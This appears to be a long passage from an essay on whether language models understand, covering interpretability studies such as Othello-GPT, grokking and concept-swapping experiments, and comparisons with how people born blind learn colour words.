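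This second point can become an excuse if defenders of the models blame every failure on missing background knowledge, because then no result could count against them. Pi and colleagues' approach is better because it could have failed. They guessed which inference was missing and supplied only that, which might have made no difference, as happened when they explained transparency. Likewise, sceptics who think a model relies on a shortcut should say what the shortcut is and find questions on which it gives the wrong answer.

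Overestimating a system's understanding seems more tempting when the system is fluent, and underestimating it when the system is unfamiliar. Since 2019, researchers have repeatedly taken high scores to mean more than they did. They have also treated some failures as permanent, only for newer models to soon stop making them.

On the ability account, understanding consists in behaviour, so enough behaviour over a wide enough range of cases would settle whether a system understands. No single test covers such a range. Evidence is strongest when people keep inventing new questions, including some aimed at suspected shortcuts, and the system keeps answering them correctly. By that standard, the models of 2025 understood simple statements of who did what to whom, and most stories involving mistaken beliefs, about as well as people or better. They made mistakes on some stories that resembled a famous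 test but had a different answer. Someone who holds the ability account can say that the models' understanding was extensive but patchy, without having to choose between "understands" and "doesn't".

On the model account, behaviour is only evidence about a system's internal representations. It can rule out particular explanations, as Pi's added sentences ruled out the idea that GPT-4 only named the label. It can also make an explanation likely, because a system that adjusts its answers correctly whenever the facts of a story change probably represents those facts in some way. But different internal representations can produce the same answers, as EQUATION and a sufficiently long table would on every question anyone had time to ask. A perfect score would therefore not show whether a model represents Anna's belief as a belief or relies on some more complicated pattern that nobody has thought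 to test for.

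## Evidence from inside language models

Some critics think we can tell what a language model contains without examining it, because we know how engineers trained it. Their argument runs:

1. Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token.
2. A system can predict tokens from statistics about which words tend to follow which.
3. Therefore a language model contains nothing but such statistics.

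The simplest system of this kind counts phrases. To continue "The best pet is a", it looks up how often "dog", "cat" and other words came next in its training text. If "dog" came next 60 times out of 100, it gives "dog" a probability of 0.6. On this view, a language model does much the same on an enormous scale, which would make it roughly similar to Block's look-up machine. Keller and Eisenmann quote the researcher David Leslie, who infers from the training objective that language models lack the basic capacity for semantics.

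The first premise is out of date for models that engineers also train on human ratings and on tasks whose results can be checked, but the bigger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Keller and Eisenmann compare training with evolution. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, a standard at least as simple as predicting text, yet it produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds.

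The comparison shows only that a simple objective can produce complex mechanisms. Most organisms never developed social bonds, and a language model might likewise have developed nothing beyond word statistics. Language models learn from statistical patterns in text, but this doesn't by itself limit them to storing those patterns. A person who worked out the rules of chess from records of games would know more than how often one move followed another. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out what it has learned.

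Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can record every number in a network as it runs, change any of them, and run it again, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, sort the field's results into three levels. At the level of concepts, a network connects different descriptions of the same thing. At the level of states of the world, it represents facts, including ones that change. At the level of principles, it replaces many memorised facts with one procedure that produces them. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to consist in grasping such connections, so their view is a version of the model account.

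### A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge

Researchers think that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of a language model's token vectors. If each vector has N numbers, at most N directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Two directions 88° apart barely interfere, because activating one at full strength registers as about a 3.5% activation of the other (cos 88° ≈ 0.035). Networks seem to use such overlapping directions to represent more concepts than each vector has numbers, which researchers call superposition. As a result, each number contributes to many concepts, and we can learn little from it alone.

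To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct each vector by combining entries from a much longer list. Training penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the use of many entries at once. Researchers then work out what each entry, or feature, corresponds to from the inputs that activate it most.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on the model Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one was active when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to text about the bridge in several languages, and to pictures of it. This showed that the feature was sensitive to the bridge. A feature for bridges in general or for famous landmarks would be too, so Templeton and colleagues also checked that this one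 was specific. Its strongest activations occurred only when the input included the Golden Gate Bridge, and it responded weakly or not at all to similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco.

They then changed the feature's value, a technique called steering. Claude normally says it has no physical form when asked about it. With the feature fixed at ten times its normal maximum, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour and its towers. It also brought conversations about other things back to the bridge.

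Other features group things that have even less in common on the surface. One responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Another team later found a feature for eyes that was active for the word in several languages, for the colon in ":)", and for lines of computer code that draw eyes. Counting phrases alone would give a system no basis for treating these inputs alike, since they share no words.

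A sparse autoencoder can split one concept into several features or pick up statistical artefacts. Heap and colleagues found that the method could produce interpretable features even from a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. A plausible label for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the concept, and much depends on how the model's output changes when researchers alter the feature.

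### What makes a state a representation

Someone who knows enough meteorology could locate the jet streams in the numbers of a climate simulation, even if no part of the program stood for a jet stream. We wouldn't normally conclude that the simulation has a concept of jet streams, because the observer uses their own knowledge to identify them from numbers that correlate with them.

Beckmann and Queloz draw on philosophers who set further requirements for an internal state to count as a representation. The state has to play a causal role in how the system deals with the thing represented, and this role has to help explain why the system succeeds. The state must also be capable of being wrong. Some philosophers think it meets this last requirement if people can correct the system's use of a concept. Others require the state to have the function of tracking something. According to the selection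 theory of content, it could acquire this function through training.

Steering shows that the bridge feature can affect what Claude writes. But the steering set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, so this result alone doesn't show how much the feature contributes when someone asks an ordinary question about San Francisco. In a more convincing test, researchers would make a limited change inside a network and predict exactly which wrong answer should follow.

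### The board inside Othello-GPT

Kenneth Li and colleagues performed such a test in 2023. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict moves in the board game Othello. Its training data consisted only of lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", with no rules and no pictures of the board. In Othello, each disc placed must trap a line of the opponent's discs against another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each square.

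Li and colleagues excluded every game that began with C5, a quarter of the possible games, from the training data. The trained network still predicted legal moves in those games, so it could not have been repeating memorised games.

They looked for the board using probes. A probe is a small classifier that other researchers had already used to detect information in networks. It receives the network's internal vectors, each labelled with the true state of one square, and learns to predict that state for new games. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

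score = w · x + b

where x is the internal vector, w is a direction the probe has learned, and b is a constant. It has one such formula for each possible state of the square, and the highest score wins. Linear probes did badly at telling black, white and empty squares apart, while more complicated probes got their error rate down to 1.7%. This left room for doubt, because a complicated probe might be working out the board for itself from information scattered around the network.

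Neel Nanda and colleagues resolved much of this doubt by changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then recovered the state of every square almost perfectly. The new labels suit the task because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players when stated in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's.

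The strongest evidence came from changing the model's representation of the board. Li and colleagues altered the internal vectors so that they represented a black disc as white, but left the list of moves in the input as it was. Othello-GPT then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal in the actual game. Li compares the model to a crow that listens to people calling out Othello moves and lays out seeds in the pattern of the board. If you rearrange the seeds and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, it is hard to maintain that the crow is just repeating sounds.

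This meets both conditions for a representation better than the bridge feature does. The network uses the board to choose its moves, and when the represented board is wrong, it makes the mistakes we would expect from that error. Later researchers found similar boards inside larger models with different designs. But Othello has only 64 squares with three possible states each, and the players can see the whole board. A network that can track such a small, closed world might not be able to track what happens in a kitchen, and Beckmann and Queloz warn against assuming that it could.

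### From a table to a rule

At their third level, Beckmann and Queloz rely on an experiment on modular addition, in which numbers start again after a certain point, as on a clock. With a modulus of 113, you subtract 113 from any total that reaches it, so 100 + 30 gives 17 instead of 130.

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on such sums without giving it the rule. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 of them, and at first the network memorised the ones in its training data but did badly on those the researchers had held back. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the held-back sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

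When Nanda and colleagues analysed the trained weights, they found that the network was adding angles. It represents a number n by cos(wn) and sin(wn), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. If k is 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 lie evenly spaced around a circle, with 100 at 318.6° and 30 at 95.6°. Adding the two angles gives 414.2°, which is one full turn plus 54.2°, the position of 17. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because a full turn around the circle has the same effect.

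It gets the combined position from two standard formulas:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For a = 100 and b = 30, the first is (0.750 × −0.097) − (−0.662 × 0.995), or about 0.586. The second is about 0.811. These are the cosine and sine of 54.2°.

The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is 17. But if k is 1, the answers 16 and 18 both score 0.998, only slightly less than the right answer. The network does the calculation with five different values of k and adds up the scores, which widens the gap. Suppose that two of the values were 1 and 20. If k is 20, then 18 scores only 0.443, but 34 scores 0.998. Over both calculations, 17 gets a total of 2, while 18 gets 1.44 and 34 gets 1.58.

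Nanda and colleagues also disabled parts of the network at different stages of training. The parts that add angles had formed before accuracy jumped, and the jump came as the memorised answers faded. Grokking occurred only when training also penalised large weights, and so penalised storing a table. Training the network to predict the right answer was therefore not enough by itself to remove the table.

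This network went from something like LOOK-UP to something like EQUATION. On the model account, it seems to meet every requirement for understanding addition modulo 113, although it understands nothing else. But few people would do the sum this way, so the result doesn't support the idea that the network's inner workings are humanlike.

### Intermediate steps in larger models

Othello-GPT and the addition network are tiny, and neither uses ordinary language. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features influence one another in a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Keller and Eisenmann describe how the model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which led to the answer, Austin. The model used the intermediate fact that Dallas is in Texas, although a model could have learned a direct association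 between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" instead. Such tracing takes a lot of manual work and succeeds only on some prompts, because researchers cannot interpret every feature.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a way to find and alter such intermediate steps (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). For each word in a model's vocabulary, they look for the internal direction that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. They average this effect over a thousand prompts so the direction reflects a general tendency to say the word rather than its use in one passage. They can list the words most active at any point, including words the model never writes.

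Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. The word "spider" was active in its middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component of the internal vectors with an "ant" component and changed nothing else, the model answered 6. On 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the answer matching the new intermediate step 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

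Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the animal swap had changed the answer directly, as it could have if the "spider" direction already contained a bit of "8". They compared it with a swap of the answers themselves. To work, the animal swap had to be made earlier in the network than the answer swap, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model identifies the animal before working out the number of legs.

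They also replaced "France" with "China" inside the model while it answered different questions. In their example, the model then gave China's capital, language and continent, as if each process that depended on the country used the same representation. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the correct new answer ranked first in only 76, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly active before the swap.

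In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "Spanish" inside the model with the one for "French". Asked to name the language, the model said French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When the researchers removed the most active of these word directions over many layers, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but it judged the sentiment of texts and the acceptability of sentences almost as well as before.

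So much of the model's fluent language does not depend on the concepts it can name and reason with. This supports critics who say that fluency proves little, but the two-step results count against their claim that fluency is all the model has. People also speak grammatically without thinking about grammar, so this division isn't a sign that the model lacks understanding. The percentages also show that the method is incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues think it captures the underlying structure only approximately, partly because it looks for concepts that correspond to single tokens.

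### Good predictions without the law or the map

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which allowed him to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later derived these orbits from a force that also explains much else:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer that could predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's law.

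Researchers trained a neural network on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits well even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. If the network had already been using something like Newton's law, these examples should have been enough for it to predict forces well, but it predicted them badly. When the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions, the result looked nothing like Newton's law and changed depending on which solar systems they used. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the problem remained even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and that the reason was still unclear.

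Vafa and colleagues have a more general version of this test. Suppose φ(x) is the true state of the world after a sequence x, such as the Othello board after a list of moves. The researchers invent a simple task in which the right answer depends only on that state, give the network a few examples, and see how it answers in other cases. They repeat this with many invented tasks and calculate two scores, where m(x) is the network's answer:

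respects states = P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguishes states = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

A network that gave the same answer to everything would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, so a network has to do well on both. In Othello, the tested networks tended to treat positions with the same legal moves as alike, even when the boards differed.

This result may be compatible with the evidence from Othello-GPT, because the experiments tested different things. Li and Nanda changed the board while the network did the task it was trained for. Vafa and colleagues tested what the network uses when it learns a new task. A network might use its representation of the board to find legal moves but not for anything else. A person who knew where all the discs were could easily answer a new question about them, so the network's understanding would be of a narrower kind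 than ours.

Vafa and another team found a similar problem with a model they had trained on street directions in Manhattan. Harvard's *Does AI understand?* reports that 99% of the model's directions were accurate. But when the researchers tried to reconstruct a map from them, they found roads that didn't exist, jumps across Central Park and diagonal routes across the street grid. Vafa says the model in effect used one map when it turned right and another when it turned left.

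The orbit result may be weaker evidence against understanding than it seems. Kepler understood a good deal about orbits without knowing Newton's law, and a network could likewise represent where planets are and how they are moving without representing the force between them. The Manhattan result is harder to dismiss, because finding routes requires only a map, and the model's directions were inconsistent with any possible map. However, researchers built each network for one narrow task, so we can't infer from these results how often large language models have the same problem.

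### Rules and shortcuts in the same model

One language model can use both rules and shortcuts at once, so we don't have to decide which of the two language models as a whole use. Beckmann and Queloz describe how a version of Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One process estimates that the total is somewhere near 92. Others work out how the total must end, including one that finds the last digit, 5. Together they make 95 the most likely answer. None of these processes is the method children learn at school, though finding the last digit resembles part of it.

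Othello-GPT is also messier than the experiments on its internal board suggest. It contains local rules that apply only when someone plays a certain square with certain neighbours occupied, and neurons that make edge squares more likely late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that it seemed to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves, when simpler rules may work just as well.

Bad mechanisms in a language model can also outweigh a good one. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that checks whether a conclusion follows logically, regardless of subject. But the models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and "institutions" than one about apples being fruits, apparently because other mechanisms respond to how plausible the statements are. People make the same kind of mistake, but Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from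 models in that they can notice and override their shortcuts, and that they look for a few principles that explain many facts. They compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

Freeborn reaches a similar view of neural networks in general, which he calls the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. He thinks they often have real internal models, but that these tend to be made of fragments that each work in a limited range of cases and may not match the subject's natural divisions. This would explain why the same system can seem to understand a subject when answering one question but not the next.

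Researchers can partly separate memorisation from reasoning in a language model. When Merullo and colleagues removed weights that matter only for particular inputs, the model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage it was given. That would be surprising if all its abilities came from memorised text.

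### Internal models and conscious experience

On the model account, the networks trained on Othello and modular addition have some understanding of those subjects, and the two-step experiments are good evidence that larger models understand some ordinary facts about spiders and countries. These findings refute the claim that a system trained only to predict can contain only word statistics. They don't show that a language model understands everything it can discuss, because researchers have traced only a small part of what happens inside one.

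Negative results need even more care. The first linear probes failed to find Othello-GPT's board because researchers had trained them to detect black and white discs, and a researcher who had stopped there might have concluded that the model didn't represent the board. Positive results can mislead too, if they only show that some information is present. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from such findings. The best evidence combines a probe with an intervention whose effect the researchers predicted.

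Researchers cannot use any of these methods to determine whether a model meets the experience requirement. They can measure what an internal state correlates with and what it causes, but not whether it feels like anything for the system to be in that state. A system with no experience could have a feature for pain that was sensitive, specific and causally important.

Gurnee and colleagues came closest to this question when they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to narrate its stream of consciousness. The model normally wrote in the language of thoughts and feelings. When they removed the most active word directions from some of the middle layers, it still wrote fluently about its own processing, but in a detached, mechanical way. The same change occurred when the model described how a person feels on opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. The intervention affected how the model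 writes about experience in general, so the result doesn't establish whether the model has experiences or lost one.

The "global workspace" in the title of Gurnee and colleagues' paper comes from a theory in neuroscience that information becomes available to consciousness when the brain broadcasts it to many separate processes. They found something similar in how Claude uses certain concepts, though without the feedback loops the theory describes in the brain. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss how Gurnee and colleagues' findings relate to the theory.

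Someone who believes that consciousness is just this kind of broadcasting could treat these findings as evidence about experience. But that inference would depend mostly on the theory, which scientists developed by comparing brain activity with reports from people they already took to be conscious. We can't start by assuming that a language model is conscious, because we are trying to find out whether there is any experience behind its reports.

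## Comparisons with people who lack a sense

In 1690 the philosopher John Locke described a studious blind man who had turned to his friends and to books to understand what sighted people see. One day the man announced that he now knew what scarlet meant. When a friend asked what it was, he said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought this showed that nobody can get the idea of a colour from words. If he was right, a machine trained only on text should be even worse off, because it has no senses.

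Psychologists can now check part of this claim. People born blind use colour words all their lives, and language models trained only on text use them too. These two groups are the best evidence we have on how much of a word's meaning a learner can pick up without the experience it names, though neither is a controlled experiment.

### Mary and the tomato

Locke's blind man might have lacked either of two things. One is knowledge about scarlet, such as which things are scarlet and which other colours it resembles. The other is knowledge of what scarlet looks like. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson invented a case that separates them. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from black-and-white books and television. Then someone lets her out, and she sees a ripe tomato. Jackson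 argued:

1. Before she left the room, Mary knew every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she saw the tomato, she learned something, namely what it is like to see red.
3. Therefore some facts about colour vision are not physical facts.

Most of the controversy is about the conclusion. David Lewis replied that Mary learned no new fact but gained abilities, such as recognising and imagining red. Jackson later gave up the argument. The second step matters more for the meaning of "red", and Lewis could accept that Mary had lacked something. Daniel Dennett rejected even that, because he thought someone who really knew every physical fact would already know what to expect from the tomato.

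On the model account, Mary understood the word "red" extremely well while she was in the room. On the ability account, she could do almost everything with the word except pick out red things by looking. Only the experience requirement, if it means having experienced the thing spoken about, clearly implies that she did not understand the word. A sorting machine with a camera is the reverse case, since it can separate ripe tomatoes from green ones, but we have little reason to think that red looks like anything to it. Giving a computer a camera would therefore supply an ability that Mary lacked, but not necessarily the experience.

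Some philosophers think conscious imagining adds to understanding in more ordinary cases too. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. The sight may deepen the person's understanding or give them a different kind of understanding.

### What people born blind know about colour

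Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, told the National Eye Institute (2021) that the usual intuition is that a blind person could learn arbitrary facts, such as that marigolds are yellow, but would not understand colour in any depth.

One way to test this is to ask people how similar different colours are. Psychologists then use a method called multidimensional scaling, which places each colour as a point so that the distances between points match the ratings as closely as possible. In its simplest form, a computer looks for the positions that minimise

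Σ (dᵢⱼ − δᵢⱼ)²

where δᵢⱼ is how different people say colours i and j are, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between their points. Suppose people rate red and yellow, yellow and green, green and blue, and blue and red as 1 unit apart, and the other two pairs as 1.4 units apart. The four colours won't fit on a line in that order, because red and blue would be at opposite ends. They fit almost perfectly on the corners of a square. With more colours the square becomes a circle, and Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, note that the method recovers the familiar colour wheel from people's numerical ratings.

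Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper compared blind, colour-blind and sighted people in 1992. *Consensus Paper*, a review of work on abstract concepts, reports that research of this kind has found that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. The colour-blind people in Shepard and Cooper's study judged the names of colours much as other sighted people did, but judged the colours themselves differently. They had learned from other people that red and green are very different, even though the two looked alike to them.

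Armin Saysani and colleagues later asked blind and sighted people to place colour words on scales such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe and slow to fast, and the two groups gave similar answers. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reported that people blind from early in life also judged red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did. Comparing scarlet to a trumpet is therefore less foolish than Locke made it sound. Sighted people often make such comparisons, and blind people seem to learn some of them.

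In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people tasks about animals, such as ordering them by size and sorting them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed about everything except colour. If the blind participants had mainly remembered descriptions they had heard, they should have done best on colour, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words. They apparently worked out many of the other features from the kind of animal and where it lived.

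In a second study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Aheimer and colleagues asked about the colours of objects. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But they agreed with sighted people that two bananas probably have the same colour and that two cars may well not, and they gave similar reasons. They also made similar inferences about invented objects when told only what kind of thing each was, and they could not have learned those inferences from a description. These blind adults knew fewer of the facts about colour than sighted people but explained them about as well, whereas Locke's followers expected blind people to have the facts without the understanding.

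### A fairy tale book and an instruction manual

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, looked more closely at how this reasoning works. They asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours manufactured objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs with similar shapes. Having many colours helped one object in each pair do its job, as with a fairy tale book, but was irrelevant or distracting for the other, as with an instruction manual.

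Both groups of people and GPT-4 gave more colours to the first kind of object. Hauptman and colleagues measured agreement with rank correlations, where 1 means two sets of answers put the objects in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. A sighted person's answers correlated at 0.72 on average with those of a separate sighted group, and a blind person's at 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.50 with those of blind and sighted people alike.

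The explanations differed more than the numbers. A sighted person said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful. A blind person said that such books are for children, and colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 gave a similar reason for the fairy tale book, but it wrote that "most I've seen" of the manuals have a base colour, although it had presumably seen none. The second explanation copied how sighted people talk, so it is weak evidence of how the model arrived at its number.

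For each pair, the researchers also calculated how many more colours people gave the first object than the second. On this stricter measure, blind people's answers correlated with those of sighted people (0.51) and GPT-4 (0.60), but the correlation between GPT-4 and sighted people was only 0.23, which could easily be chance. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colour from language in partly different ways. They treat the version of GPT-4 they used as text-only, but other researchers class GPT-4 as trained on images too. If it was, the experiment is weaker evidence of what can be learned from text alone.

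### Two forms of colour knowledge in the brain

Blind and sighted people might both say that strawberries are red but store that knowledge differently. In 2020 Xiaoying Wang and colleagues compared brain activity in the two groups as they thought about the colours of objects. One region, in the left anterior temporal lobe, carried this knowledge in both groups. Other regions, including some involved in seeing colours, carried it only in sighted people. Wang and colleagues concluded that the human brain holds at least two forms of knowledge about objects, one that comes from the senses and another from language and reasoning. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review of such research, reports that visual areas encode the similarities between colours in sighted people, while language-related areas encode them in blind people.

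A sighted person who says that strawberries are red has two forms of knowledge, only one of which a blind person shares. The two forms are not fully independent, however. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* argues that even the knowledge in the visual areas seems to need a connection with the brain's language system.

Brain activity in people born blind also depends partly on whether they can perceive the thing a word names. Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, found this effect in the anterior temporal lobe. They compared responses to "red" and "rainbow" with responses to "rain" and "cup", which name things a blind person can perceive, and to abstract words such as "justice". To someone born blind, a rainbow is an object in the world, like rain, but they know of it without perceiving it, as they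 know of justice.

Both sides of the argument about machines can use these findings. If the language-based form is enough for a blind person to understand "red", it is harder to say that a machine fails to understand the word just because it has only had text. But anyone who says that a machine understands "red" exactly as sighted people do has to explain what it has in place of the other form.

### Colour in networks trained on text

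In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested whether text-only language models arrange colours as people perceive them. They compared the distances between the models' vectors for colour words with distances in CIELAB, a standard colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. The models were not explicitly taught which colours look alike, but people use "red" and "orange" in related contexts, and learning to predict text was enough to reproduce some of the pattern.

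In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether language models could use the pattern and connect it to actual colours. They showed models a few colour words paired with the numbers that computers use to specify colours, then asked them to name further colours from the numbers alone. Small models did badly, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, could name colours that were not among its examples. When Patel and Pavlick shifted the whole colour space, so that every word was paired with a new colour but the relations between colours stayed the same, the largest model could still learn the new pairings from a few examples. It could not do so when the pairings were random. It seems to have already had most of the structure of these relations and to have needed only a few examples to connect it to particular colours.

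The examples were numbers, which, like words, have no colour themselves. Mary had all such numbers in her room. The experiment shows that text can contain the relations between colours in enough detail to be useful, but it doesn't address what any colour looks like.

Raja Marjieh and colleagues extended the method to other senses. They asked GPT models to judge from written descriptions how similar pairs of stimuli were in six areas, including pitch, loudness, taste and colour. The models' judgements correlated significantly with people's in all six. Mapping the colour judgements by similarity produced the colour wheel, and mapping the pitch judgements produced a spiral in which notes an octave apart lie close together, as they do in human hearing. Writing therefore contains a lot of information about how things look and sound.

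### Smelling a flower

People know more about a word than similarities within one sense. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues compared human and machine ratings of about 4,400 words on 18 scales. Seven scales were non-sensory, such as how exciting or pleasant the thing is. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. The other five concerned movements of body parts, such as the hands or feet. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with more than 4,000 raters in total.

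For each scale, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no clear sign that the model did worse.

| Model | Trained on | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
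| Gemini 1.0 | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models reached the human standard on six of the 14 non-sensory comparisons and on none of the 22 that involved senses or movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movements than about how things look and smell, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. If the first explanation is right, more or better text would help.

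When the researchers asked models how much "you" experience something, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it instead. Such wording may also affect people's answers. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* asked blind and sighted participants how much "people" experience objects through each sense, and found that the two groups answered similarly. A study that asked deaf participants how much "you" experience things found that they gave lower ratings for sound than hearing people did. The reworded question tests knowledge of ordinary human experience. Mary could have answered it perfectly from her room, so a model's low score shows gaps in its knowledge about people and is not direct evidence that it lacks experiences.

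### What images changed

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that GPT-4's ratings correlated more strongly with human ratings than GPT-3.5's did. The correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for vision and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy a thing is to imagine, but only from 0.38 to 0.58 for feet and legs.

Xu and colleagues think images were responsible for much of this improvement. Scales more closely related to vision did improve more, as their explanation would predict. A scale's relevance to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between the OpenAI models and 26% between the Google models. Ratings for touch also improved, which makes sense if you can learn something about how a cactus feels from a picture of it.

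This is suggestive, but the companies have not published everything that changed between these models, and images were certainly not the only difference. Other results fit the explanation badly. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 had no particular advantage over earlier models in visual judgements. Gemini, despite its training on images, fell short of the human standard on every sensory scale in the table.

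Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, accept that visual input helps but ask how far language and sensory experience can be separated, since language already contains so much sensory information. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* found that GPT-4 links colours to concepts much as people do, but it has the same problem, because it does not establish how much of this GPT-4 learned from words and how much from images. To find out, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical networks, one with images and one without.

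### Better ratings without new senses

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained a language model further on human sensory and motor ratings of English words, a cheaper method than adding cameras. The model, GPT-4o-mini, is a small OpenAI model that accepts images, but before this training its ratings for vision were unrelated to people's, with a correlation of −0.08. Afterward, on words it had not trained on, its correlation with people rose above 0.8 on seven of 11 scales. Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its ratings of English words, so it had learned more than a list of English answers.

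The model acquired no new sense in the process. It could now report that shouting involves the ears and mouth about as well as a person could, because people had in effect told it. This confirms that high ratings are not evidence of experience. What it learned was also limited, since a version trained on sensory information in a question-and-answer format hardly improved at giving ratings. A person who learned which things smell strong could presumably use that knowledge in either format.

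*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) reports a similar contrast in 21 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly they relate a word to colour, emotion or morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, while a correlation of about 0.89 would be expected between two groups of people. Larger models' ratings were closer to people's.

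In another experiment, they asked the models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. A person asked about art might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and motor properties, internal states and emotions, social properties, and word associations. The correlation between a model's pattern of answers and people's was never above 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models were no better. A further experiment with different words had similar results.

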